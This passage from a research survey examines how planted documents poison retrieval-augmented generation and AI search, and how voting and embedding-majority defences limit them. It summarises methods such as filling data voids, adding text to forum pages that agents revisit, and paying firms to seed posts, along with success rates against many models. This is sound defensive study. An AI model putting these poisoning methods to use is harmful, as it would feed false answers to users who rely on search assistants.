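But Nie and colleagues built an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, assuming the attacker has an openly available model of the same type as the victim's reranker. On the fuller pipeline, it succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, and between 89% and 96% of the time across all the question sets and models in the main comparison. It did worst, at about 70% to 77%, with the smallest chunks and a method that embeds the whole document before cutting it. A version that accounted only for retrieval succeeded 14% of the time, about the same as PoisonedRAG.

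A reranker replaces the scores in the formula but doesn't change the number of places. It can make each planted passage much harder to write without increasing the number the attacker needs. Chunking might even reduce the number of documents needed, because one long document yields many chunks, and several of them could take places unless the operator limits how many may come from the same source.

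Filters have a similar weakness, and they can also worsen ranking on clean data. Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects any document containing too many of the question's words. Even their most lenient setting, which rejects only documents with nearly all of those words, removed every planted document written with knowledge of the full question. Ranking quality on clean data, scored from 0 to 1, fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. Against an attacker who knew only four words, the same setting still let planted documents through for 78% of SciFact questions. A much stricter setting cut that to about 5% but lowered ranking quality on clean SciFact data to 0.082. Methods that split documents and average the fragments' embeddings, such as the one in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), are closer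 to the voting defences in a later section.

### Planted pages in deployed AI search

On the live web, an attacker doesn't know k or the scoring rule, and the assistant may turn one question into several searches. Attackers have the best chance in a data void, a topic with little or no reliable material on the web. Honest pages score low there, and there may be fewer than k of them.

Germain filled such a void with one page, a blog post about hot dogs. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he put it on a personal website without much traffic. In his own article, which the Namibian Sun reprinted, he adds that the chatbots sometimes said the claim might be a joke.

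Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of stunt experimentally in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They made up 56 harmless claims, published one page for each, and put questions containing the relevant terms to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Of 504 answers, 31% cited the planted page, used its content or at least listed it as a source. Not all of these count as capture, because some expressed doubt. In 109 answers, 22% of the total, the assistant used or cited the page without any warning.

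Where the page was hosted mattered most. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. The 15 pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine appeared in no answers, as one would expect of pages that never reached the cut-off. Features supposed to make a page attractive to AI search, such as statistics and an early summary, had no detectable effect. Claims tied to recent news did best and conspiracy theories did worst. Guerra and colleagues also cite work by Alyukov and colleagues that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than a flood of disinformation.

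*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on planting more than one page. The researchers studied ten AI search platforms, six of them Chinese. They posted nine articles about a made-up concept, each on a different site that the platforms often cite, and eight of the ten platforms cited one within seven days. This is probably the experiment that Southern described, as Southern's count of four would match the English-language platforms among the eight. The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented topics and only three posts for each. The planting worked for nine of the topics, each on between three and eight platforms, and 29% of all 2,100 answers repeated a planted detail.

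The planted posts had much less effect when they competed with existing pages. Once a platform had first cited a post about the made-up concept, 63% of its later answers cited one and 32% repeated a planted detail. For a matter of opinion already widely discussed online, only three platforms cited the posts, and the corresponding figures were 19% and 3.5%. The topics also differed in other ways, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to prior coverage. The ranking condition does predict such a gap, because established pages raise the scores that a new page has to exceed.

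Publishing more posts did not reliably make up for a poorly placed site. In five matched comparisons, the article on a site that the platforms often cite always appeared first. On sites they rarely cite, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week. Germain succeeded with a personal site, so self-hosting does not always fail, though his site may already have been in the search indexes. On one well-placed site, citations rose from 24 with 1 post to 128 with 20, but each number of posts was tested on a different topic, so some of the increase may not be due to volume.

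An attacker can also add text to a page that already ranks instead of trying to get a new one ranked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report. These agents kept returning to the same forum threads and videos, even for differently worded questions. In simulations that altered the search results but not the live web, adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get whatever the attacker was promoting into the report. The page came up in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what was being promoted. Because the attacker plants no new documents, the contaminated fraction depends on whether one counts pages or words.

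People already plant documents for money. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm put 13 posts on five sites within half an hour, and less than an hour after the last post, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its details. This was one purchase and one platform. Beijing Youth Daily describes a scheme, exposed in March 2026, that used mass-produced articles and fake reviews to get a nonexistent smart wristband onto AI recommendation lists. The newspaper does not say how many pages that took, and it found that the trade continued after the exposure. Zhang and colleagues report that a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation after realising it was a target.

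Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. But removing planted pages does not immediately undo their effect. Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles from their main experiment after eleven days, and four days later Doubao was still citing the ones about the made-up concept.

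## How many retrieved passages must be false before the answer changes?

A planted passage that reaches the context can still fail to change the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studies this stage separately from retrieval by altering passages after the retriever has chosen them. The system gave three passages at a time to a compressed version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights. Software altered up to three of the passages by swapping a name or number or negating a statement. Fasolino then compared the answer with the one the model gave from the original passages.

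| Passages altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | False value repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The third column covers only questions the model answered correctly from the original passages. It counts every case where the model then failed to give the correct answer, including refusals. The fourth column counts answers that contain the false value, which is a closer measure of capture. Much of the difference between the columns comes from refusals, whose rate doubled as the number of altered passages rose from zero to three. The fourth column still overstates capture, because in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

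The capture threshold therefore depends heavily on what counts as success. Altering two of the three passages was enough to eliminate half of the correct answers, but altering all three still did not make the model repeat false values half of the time. A deliberate attacker would probably succeed more often by making every edit support the same chosen answer, which these edits did not do. In an earlier run, the model's output described its context as placing the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany".

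The fall from 23.5% to 15.2% in the fourth column may not mean much. Fasolino suggests that refusals replace false answers once the whole context is corrupt. But about half of the 105 runs in the last row used negation, and the model almost never repeated a negated statement. In the nine or so runs with three altered numbers, it repeated a false number every time.

There were only 37 different questions, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the 72.0% figure runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rows also cover different mixes of questions, because the software could only alter passages that contained something to swap or negate.

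Altering one passage out of three could spoil over a third of the correct answers because the other two did not necessarily contain the answer. Fasolino had added ten passages with the relevant facts because many of the original ones were too terse, and the top three usually included one of the added passages. If that was the only passage of the three with the answer, altering it left no correct evidence in the context.

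### When the context conflicts with stored knowledge

Fasolino also ran the model without any passages and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It got 83.7% of the answers right, compared with 77.6% when it had the original passages. The two conditions used different instructions, so the six-point gap can't be attributed to the passages alone. In another test, the model received three true but irrelevant passages and declined to answer in all 147 runs.

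This happened because the normal instructions required the model to answer only from the context. It followed them so strictly that its stored knowledge, which was enough to answer most of the questions, had no effect, so the altered passages did not have to overcome it. The questions were about well-known subjects, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens with facts the model never learned.

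Stored knowledge does not reliably protect a model from corrupted passages. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 questions under each of several conditions. Without retrieval, their accuracy ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%. With clean passages, all five scored at least 98.6%. Corrupted passages then lowered accuracy by 10 to 71 points, and several models did worse than they had with no passages at all. In one comparison, the model with 4.5 points more stored knowledge was 45 points less accurate under corruption, although the two were almost equally accurate with clean passages.

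Some vulnerability is hard to avoid, because a RAG system is supposed to let new documents override outdated knowledge. A model that always preferred what it learned in training would resist planted passages, but it would also ignore genuine corrections.

### Attacks with a single document

Several attacks need only one planted document per question. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, with five passages in the context. The models gave the attacker's answer for 84% to 98% of the questions.

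Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five such attacks, including their own, on eight models. They used 100 questions from each of three question sets and kept only those that the system answered correctly without poison. The table averages their results over the three sets.

| Model | Average of the five attacks | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 49% | 90% |
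| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 47% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 38% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 37% | 52% |

The attacks succeeded 73% of the time on average against the first four models, which are small or cheap, and 54% of the time against the other four, which Zhurekbay and colleagues class as frontier models. But newer models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.2 was much more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 was only slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o on average, but far more vulnerable to the attack that worked best against GPT-5.5. A different attack worked best against GPT-5.2, so an attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can't be sure which attack to choose.

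Attack success rates can differ as much between studies as between models. One version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded against GPT-4o 85% to 89% of the time in their own tests, but 36% to 57% of the time in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues. The two groups selected questions differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The reported success rate also depends on how responses are scored. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, used a language model to judge whether each response endorsed the false answer. By that measure, PoisonedRAG with a single planted text succeeded 34% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues, who only checked whether the response contained the false answer, reported 56% for the same attack, model and question set.

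Under this stricter scoring, the attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 82% of the questions in two sets and 40% in the third. Against a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the rates were 74%, 81% and 50%. The larger model was no safer on average, but it was also from an earlier generation.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are also vulnerable. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can query the system, see its reasoning and revise the planted document up to three times. Under these conditions, a single document captured Qwen3 on 71% to 80% of questions and GLM-4.5 on 52% to 71%, depending on the question set.

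They also compared an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights to one of the same size trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An older attack succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the R1-trained one. Their own attack succeeded 72% of the time on the ordinary model and 74% on the R1-trained one. Reasoning seems to have helped against the older attack, which was designed for ordinary models, but not against theirs, which was designed for reasoning models.

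*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 61% to 91% on four small models, also with one planted document per question. But its test collection for Natural Questions had fewer than 130 clean passages and 100 planted ones. Documents planted for other questions also reached the top five, and on average 47% of the top five passages were planted. These results are therefore weak evidence of what one false passage can do among four clean ones.

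### Measuring the influence of one passage

A passage's influence can be defined as the amount by which removing it lowers the log-odds of an answer. If C is the set of passages, q the question and p the probability that the model gives answer a, the log-odds and the influence of passage i are

$$L_a(C) = \log\frac{p(a \mid q, C)}{1-p(a \mid q, C)}, \qquad I_i = L_a(C) - L_a(C \setminus \{i\})$$

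A positive influence means that the passage supports the answer. Log-odds are easier to add up than probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses them for this reason when it fits a linear model to the effects of different sources. In the simplest version, each passage contributes a fixed weight w_i, and b is what the model's stored knowledge contributes:

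$$L_a(C) = b + \sum_{i \in C} w_i$$

Take the bridge that opened in 1932, and suppose the model will answer either 1932 or 1938. Measure the log-odds of 1938, so that positive numbers favour the false year. Stored knowledge contributes −1.0, and each of four honest passages contributes −0.8 because it mentions the date only in passing. A confident planted passage contributes 5.0. The total is

$$-1.0 - 4 \times 0.8 + 5.0 = 0.8$$

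This gives 1938 a probability of 69%. Without the planted passage, the log-odds would be −4.2 and the probability 1.5%. The planted passage outweighs four accurate ones and the model's stored knowledge combined. A fifth accurate passage would produce a tie, and a sixth would make 1932 the more likely answer again.

As with a mean, nothing in the example limits how much one item can contribute. If the system could cap each passage's weight at 1.0, as Huber's estimators cap the influence of a data point, the planted passage would raise the log-odds only to −3.2. The attacker would then need five planted passages to make 1938 the more likely answer.

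Real weights have to be estimated. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random subsets of the sources, records how the probability of the original response changes and fits a linear model to the results. The fit is often good, and a few sources usually explain most of a statement. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to estimate the weights for a context of 98 sentences.

### Where adding up influences fails

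Suppose the attacker plants two passages that make the same claim, and the second adds nothing to the effect of the first. With the four honest passages present, the log-odds of 1938 are 0.8 if at least one planted passage is there and −4.2 if neither is. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though removing both lowers the log-odds by 5.0. An operator who tests passages one at a time would conclude that both are harmless.

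A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each planted passage a weight of 2.5. This divides the credit sensibly, but every prediction is off by 1.25. For one planted passage, the fitted model predicts log-odds of −0.45, and so the answer 1932, but the actual answer is 1938.

Passages can also change each other's effect. A note that a database lists the wrong opening date has little effect on its own, but it can cancel the effect of a passage from that database, so the note can't be given a single fixed weight.

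The example allowed only two answers, so anything that made 1932 less likely made 1938 more likely. In Fasolino's experiment, the model could also decline to answer, so a false passage could make the correct answer less likely without making the false one much more likely. Predicting capture then requires a separate score for each possible response, including a refusal.

### Tracing influence to individual words

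Removing passages requires running the model many times. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, instead used gradients to estimate how much each token matters:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_j) = \lVert \nabla_{x_j} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2$$

Here x_j is the embedding of token j and y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The score measures how strongly a tiny change in x_j would affect the probability of y. Like the influence function in robust statistics, it describes small changes, so it does not directly measure the effect of deleting the token. It also has no sign, so it can't distinguish support from opposition.

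Their method looks for words that score highly in several retrieved passages. It then repeats the calculation with each candidate word or phrase in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again. They tested it on PoisonedRAG with its usual five texts per question. With balanced settings and three models, the method detected 88% of the poisoned contexts and identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81%. It raised false alarms on 13% of clean contexts.

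Clean passages that agree can look like a coordinated attack. In 17 clean contexts with at least three passages supporting the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. The method is also unvalidated against single-document attacks, which may contain no repeated claim for it to find.

Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one question in a thousand had a poisoned context, the method would raise about 150 false alarms for every real detection. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screening step rather than as a way to block answers automatically.

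### A mean, a median or neither?

If a model weighed all passages equally, adding clean ones would dilute a planted one. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this by keeping one planted passage in the context and increasing the total number of passages from 1 to 20. The context share fell from 100% to 5%, but their attack's success rate hardly changed:

| Passages in the context | Context share | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
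|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 33% | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 5% | 93% | 83% |

The position of the planted passage among five made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found similar attack success rates with 5 and 30 retrieved passages.

Neither a mean nor a median behaves this way. A single false value among twenty could hardly move a median if the others agreed. But the clean passages in these tests probably did not all give the correct answer, since usually few of the top five are relevant and lower-ranked passages are less likely to be. Adding irrelevant passages lowers the share of the context that is false without adding evidence against the false answer.

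Relevant, correct evidence can weaken a planted passage, but how much depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that supplies additional correct knowledge. On Natural Questions, it reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one planted text from 69% to 14%, but it reduced the success rate of one version of their own single-passage attack only from 97% to 80%.

The model therefore behaves more like a weighted average, with each passage weighted by its content, than like a mean or a median. Irrelevant passages get almost no weight, while a passage that answers the question directly can get a lot. The attacker writes the planted passage and so has some control over its weight. For many questions, one planted passage in twenty is enough to change the answer, so the breakdown point of the context can be as low as 5%. For others, a planted passage fails even when it is the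 only passage in the context.

### Combining retrieval and reading

For one planted document, the overall success rate is the chance that the system retrieves it, r, multiplied by the chance that it captures the answer once retrieved, g. In the test by Zhao and colleagues on Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B received five passages from the same collection of about 2.7 million that the PoisonedRAG experiment used. The system retrieved the planted document for 97% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 84.5% of those:

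$$\mathrm{ASR}(1) = r \times g = 0.97 \times 0.845 \approx 0.82$$

The capture threshold at a success rate of 80% is therefore one document, or about 0.00004% of the collection. The attacker in this test could ask the system six questions before writing the document. Without those questions, the attack succeeded 73% of the time, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The main limit on an attack can be either retrieval or whether the retrieved document changes the answer. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen3 on Natural Questions, revising the planted document raised its retrieval rate only from 88% to 95%, but doubled its success rate once retrieved, from 39% to 78%. The second increase accounts for most of the rise in overall success from 34% to 74%. A reranker can instead make retrieval the main obstacle.

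A simple model can show what happens when retrieval is harder. Suppose the attacker plants m documents for a question, the system retrieves each one independently with probability r, and extra planted passages do not make the model any more likely to give the false answer. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(m) = g\,[1-(1-r)^m]$$

With g fixed at 84.5%, the thresholds are:

| Chance of retrieving each document | Documents needed for 50% success | Documents needed for 80% success |
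|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 15% | 6 | 19 |

The 97% is the measured rate, while the other two are invented. In this model, the success rate can't exceed g, so it wouldn't reach 90% with any number of documents.

Both assumptions may be wrong, with opposite effects on the threshold. Documents written for the same question are likely to fail for the same reason, such as a reranker that rejects them all, so the attacker would need more documents than the table indicates. But several planted passages that agree may change the model's answer when one would not, which would raise g and lower the threshold.

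The estimate is also specific to one attack and one set of questions. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, Zhao and colleagues' system retrieved the planted document 99% of the time, but their attack succeeded on only 40% of the questions. A version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 60% in the same test. One planted document was therefore still enough to reach a 50% success rate, but only with the second attack.

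## How does voting over separately read passages limit an attacker?

When a model reads all its passages together, one planted passage can outweigh nineteen others because nothing caps its influence. An operator can cap it by having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a vote among the answers. A planted passage then controls only one vote, however persuasive it is. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this method isolate-then-aggregate. Its system, RobustRAG, was the first defence of this kind with a certificate of robustness.

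### One passage, one vote

RobustRAG retrieves ten passages by default. It gives the model the question with one passage at a time and instructs it to reply "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant. For a multiple-choice question, the system ignores these abstentions and picks the answer with the most votes.

Let the right answer have a votes and the runner-up b. By replacing one passage, an attacker can at most take a vote from the right answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After r replacements, the right answer still has at least a − r votes and no other answer has more than b + r. The right answer is therefore certain to win if

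$$a - r > b + r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a - b > 2r$$

Suppose six of the ten passages about the bridge lead the model to answer 1932, one leads it to answer 1938, and it abstains on the other three, so 1932 leads by five votes. An attacker who replaces two passages can narrow the vote to 4–3 at most, and 1932 still wins. Replacing three can give 1938 a 4–3 win, so the capture threshold is three passages in the worst case. An attacker who wanted a year with no votes could only tie 3–3 by replacing three, and would need to replace four to win outright.

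The proof holds for any planted passages, however cleverly they are written. If all ten passages give the right answer, the vote withstands four replacements and ties at five, which matches the median's breakdown point of one half. Abstentions and wrong answers from clean passages reduce the number of replacements the vote can withstand.

An attacker who can only add documents has less control. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, so Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the k − r highest-ranked honest passages and require the leading answer to be ahead by more than r votes. If the three abstentions in the example come from the lowest-ranked passages, three planted passages displace only those, and 1932 wins 6–4. If the three lowest-ranked passages all support 1932, then 1932 loses 3–4.

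The rule a − b > 2r also applies to a vote that may already include planted passages. An operator who sees a 6–1 vote for 1932 doesn't know whether any of the ten passages are planted, but if at most two are, replacing them with the honest passages they displaced would still leave 1932 ahead. In that case the attacker did not decide the vote, though 1932 may still be wrong because the honest passages may be wrong.

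The model can also read passages in small groups, which gives it more evidence for each answer but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three produce four votes, and even if all four would otherwise agree, the vote withstands only one bad group. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, reading passages individually lowered accuracy by seven percentage points when there was no attack, and groups of three eliminated the loss.

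### Combining answers in free text

A simple count fails when answers are sentences, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

The keyword variant extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer the question using only the remaining keywords, listed alphabetically. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least 20% of the answers that were not abstentions. One planted passage can therefore add a new word to the list by itself if there are five or fewer such answers, but not if there are ten, because the word would then have to appear in two of them.

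Some keywords will survive and others will fail whatever the attacker does. The procedure tries every combination of the remaining keywords, runs the model on each resulting list, and certifies the question only if the answer is right every time.

The decoding variant builds the answer one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system then adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so r planted passages cannot overturn a lead of more than r. For long answers, the system can also require a minimum lead. If no token has it, the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

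The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on 100 questions per question set. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system can be proven to answer correctly when one of ten passages is planted, no matter what that passage says. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about the news.

| Question set and method | Accuracy without defence or attack | Accuracy with defence, no attack | Certified accuracy |
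|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |

Voting reduces accuracy only slightly here, but free-text answers are much harder to certify than multiple-choice ones. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are planted, reaching zero when five of the ten are planted.

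The system does better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage succeeded 37% of the time without a defence, 12% with the keyword defence and 7% with the decoding defence. For prompt injection, in which the passage contains instructions to the model rather than false evidence, the rates were 85%, 11% and 7%. The defended system answered 62% to 65% of the questions correctly under these attacks, but its certified accuracy was only 26% to 29%, so roughly a third of the questions were answered correctly without a guarantee against a better attack.

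RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Reading ten passages separately does not take ten times as long, because each reading covers only one passage.

### Searching for passages that agree

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which matters most for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose passages, then has the model read the chosen passages together.

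As in RobustRAG, the model first answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that lead to "I don't know". A second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradiction. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, known as a maximum independent set. Twenty passages give about a million possible sets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

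If several sets of agreeing passages are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if passages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do 1, 2 and 5, the system keeps 1, 2 and 3. The reasoning is that search engines have fought manipulation for decades, so a planted page is more likely to rank low than high.

The system selects exactly the honest passages when the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, fewer than half the passages are planted, the honest passages all agree, and every planted passage contradicts every honest one. Under these conditions, any consistent set that includes a planted passage can contain only planted passages, so it is smaller than the set of honest ones.

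Shen and colleagues also prove that, even with an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the checker's errors are rare enough. For small numbers of passages, they relied on simulations in which the checker wrongly reported a contradiction between 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The chance of failure stayed near zero with up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

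Both the proof and the simulations assume that errors occur independently. This assumption is doubtful if an attacker has found a way to fool the checker, because the same trick may work against every honest passage.

Shen and colleagues tested the method using GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt injection in one of ten passages. Another language model scored the biographies on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Top passage planted | Tenth passage planted | Biographies, no attack | Tenth passage planted |
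|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

On short answers, keyword voting and ReliabilityRAG perform fairly similarly under attack. On biographies, keyword voting lowers the score by about 20 points even without an attack, while ReliabilityRAG barely lowers it.

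In another test, the attacker controlled the four lowest-ranked of ten passages. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG was right about 52% of the time, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. But only 26% of the passages originally retrieved contained the right answer, and the researchers replaced the rest before the test. Without that replacement, the passages the attacker didn't control would have formed a consistent majority much less often.

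The median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral-7B, mostly because the model had to answer from each passage separately.

### Sampling passages by rank

With 50 passages there are too many sets to check, so ReliabilityRAG has a variant that uses sampling. It gives each passage a weight, usually higher for higher-ranked passages. In each of T rounds, it draws m passages at random according to the weights, and the model answers from this small context. The system then searches the T answers for the largest consistent set, as before.

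Let η be the planted passages' share of the total weight. Each draw is clean with probability 1 − η, so a context of m independent draws is clean with probability

$$p_{\text{clean}} = (1-\eta)^m$$

Under a simple majority rule, most contexts should be clean. With many rounds, this requires p_clean to exceed one half:

$$(1-\eta)^m > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < 1 - 2^{-1/m}$$

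| Passages per context (m) | Tolerable share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 16% |

Larger contexts give the model more to work with, but each extra passage is another chance to draw a planted one.

With a finite number of rounds, chance also affects whether most contexts are clean. In Shen and colleagues' example, m = 2, η = 10% and there are 20 rounds, so each context is clean with probability 81%. They show that at least half the contexts are clean with probability at least 97.9%. This bound is cautious, since the exact probability that more than half are clean is about 99.8%. The system must still identify the clean majority, and clean contexts can lack the answer.

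The limit applies to the total weight of the attacker's passages, not their number. In the tests, each of the 50 passages had 10% less weight than the one above it, so the top passage had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. With two passages per context, the limit is 29% of the total weight. An attacker who controls the top three passages or the bottom 38 stays within it, but one who controls the top four or the bottom 39 exceeds it.

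The measured results also depend on rank. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, a planted passage captured the answer about 22% of the time when it was ranked first and about 1% when it was ranked last. When the planted passage was ranked first, ReliabilityRAG did worse than RobustRAG, which treats all ranks alike. Relying on rank is a poor defence in a data void, where a planted page may well rank first.

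Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to get past the contradiction check. Under this attack, a top-ranked planted passage was selected for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the attack was also less persuasive. The sampling variant took 1.32 seconds per question, versus 0.25 seconds for ordinary RAG with 50 passages.

### Majorities in embedding space

Two defences from 2026 save time by looking for a majority among vectors instead of answers, so the language model answers only once.

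*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. It joins the embeddings of the passages in each combination end to end to make one vector. It then looks for the smallest ball centred on one of these vectors that contains more than half of them, measuring distance as an angle. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in the central combination, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the average to the model in place of the text.

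For this to work, more than half of the combinations must be free of planted passages. With K passages, r of them planted, and combinations of n, the condition is

$$\binom{K-r}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 combinations of three are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, which is fewer than half, so the condition fails. Retrieving more passages raises the share of planted passages that the vote can tolerate, but never above about 21% for combinations of three. For large K, the condition approaches (1 − r/K)ⁿ > 1/2, the same as for sampling.

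The guarantee limits how far the centre can move. Let R be a radius such that a ball of that size around the clean centre still contains a majority of the vectors after the attacker has changed r passages. The smallest ball containing a majority after the attack then has a radius of at most R. Any two majorities share at least one vector, so the old and new centres are at most 2R apart. In practice, Tan and colleagues use a faster approximation, which limits the movement to three times an estimated radius.

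This limit applies to an embedding, not to the answer, and it is loose. With Mistral-7B under attack, the average limit was between 1.21 and 1.55 radians, depending on the question set and the attack. Two vectors at a right angle, or 1.57 radians, have no similarity by this measure. To conclude that the chosen combination is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that clean combinations cluster together and that every combination with a planted passage lies clearly outside the cluster.

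*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about an encoder's hidden state, the internal list of numbers it computes from a text. The encoder, which is separate from the model that answers, reads the question alone and then with each passage. The difference between the two hidden states is the shift that the passage causes. The system ignores dimensions that barely change, shortens unusually long shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic the passages share.

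RAGSentinel then computes the geometric median of the remaining shifts. It scores each passage by how much the direction of its shift differs from that of the median and those of its nearest neighbours. It passes on at most half of the passages, five out of ten.

Quan and colleagues prove that the selected half contains no planted passage under three main assumptions. Planted passages must be in the minority, the honest shifts must lie close together, and every planted shift must point in a clearly different direction from every honest one. How close together the honest shifts must lie depends on the number of planted passages, r. If Δ is the largest distance between two honest shifts and ρ is the length of their average, the proof requires

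$$\Delta < \rho\,\frac{k-2r}{k}$$

With ten passages, Δ must be less than 80% of ρ if one is planted and less than 20% if four are. An operator can't check this for a real question without knowing which passages are honest. But the operator can see the vote count, and has to assume only a limit on the number of planted passages.

In the experiments, the protection also weakened before planted passages reached a majority. When two of the ten passages were planted, PoisonedRAG succeeded less than 14% of the time on all three question sets. With four or more, it succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

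Tan and colleagues and Quan and colleagues each compared their defence with RobustRAG, using either its keyword variant or its default setup. Both groups used Mistral-7B and one PoisonedRAG passage, but Tan's group retrieved eight passages and Quan's retrieved ten. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage.

| Study | Defence | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, attack success | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, attack success |
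|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | None | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| Tan and colleagues | RobustRAG | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| Tan and colleagues | PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Quan and colleagues | None | 53% | 40% | 38% | 60% |
| Quan and colleagues | RobustRAG | 69% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
| Quan and colleagues | RAGSentinel | 63% | 4% | 63% | 9% |

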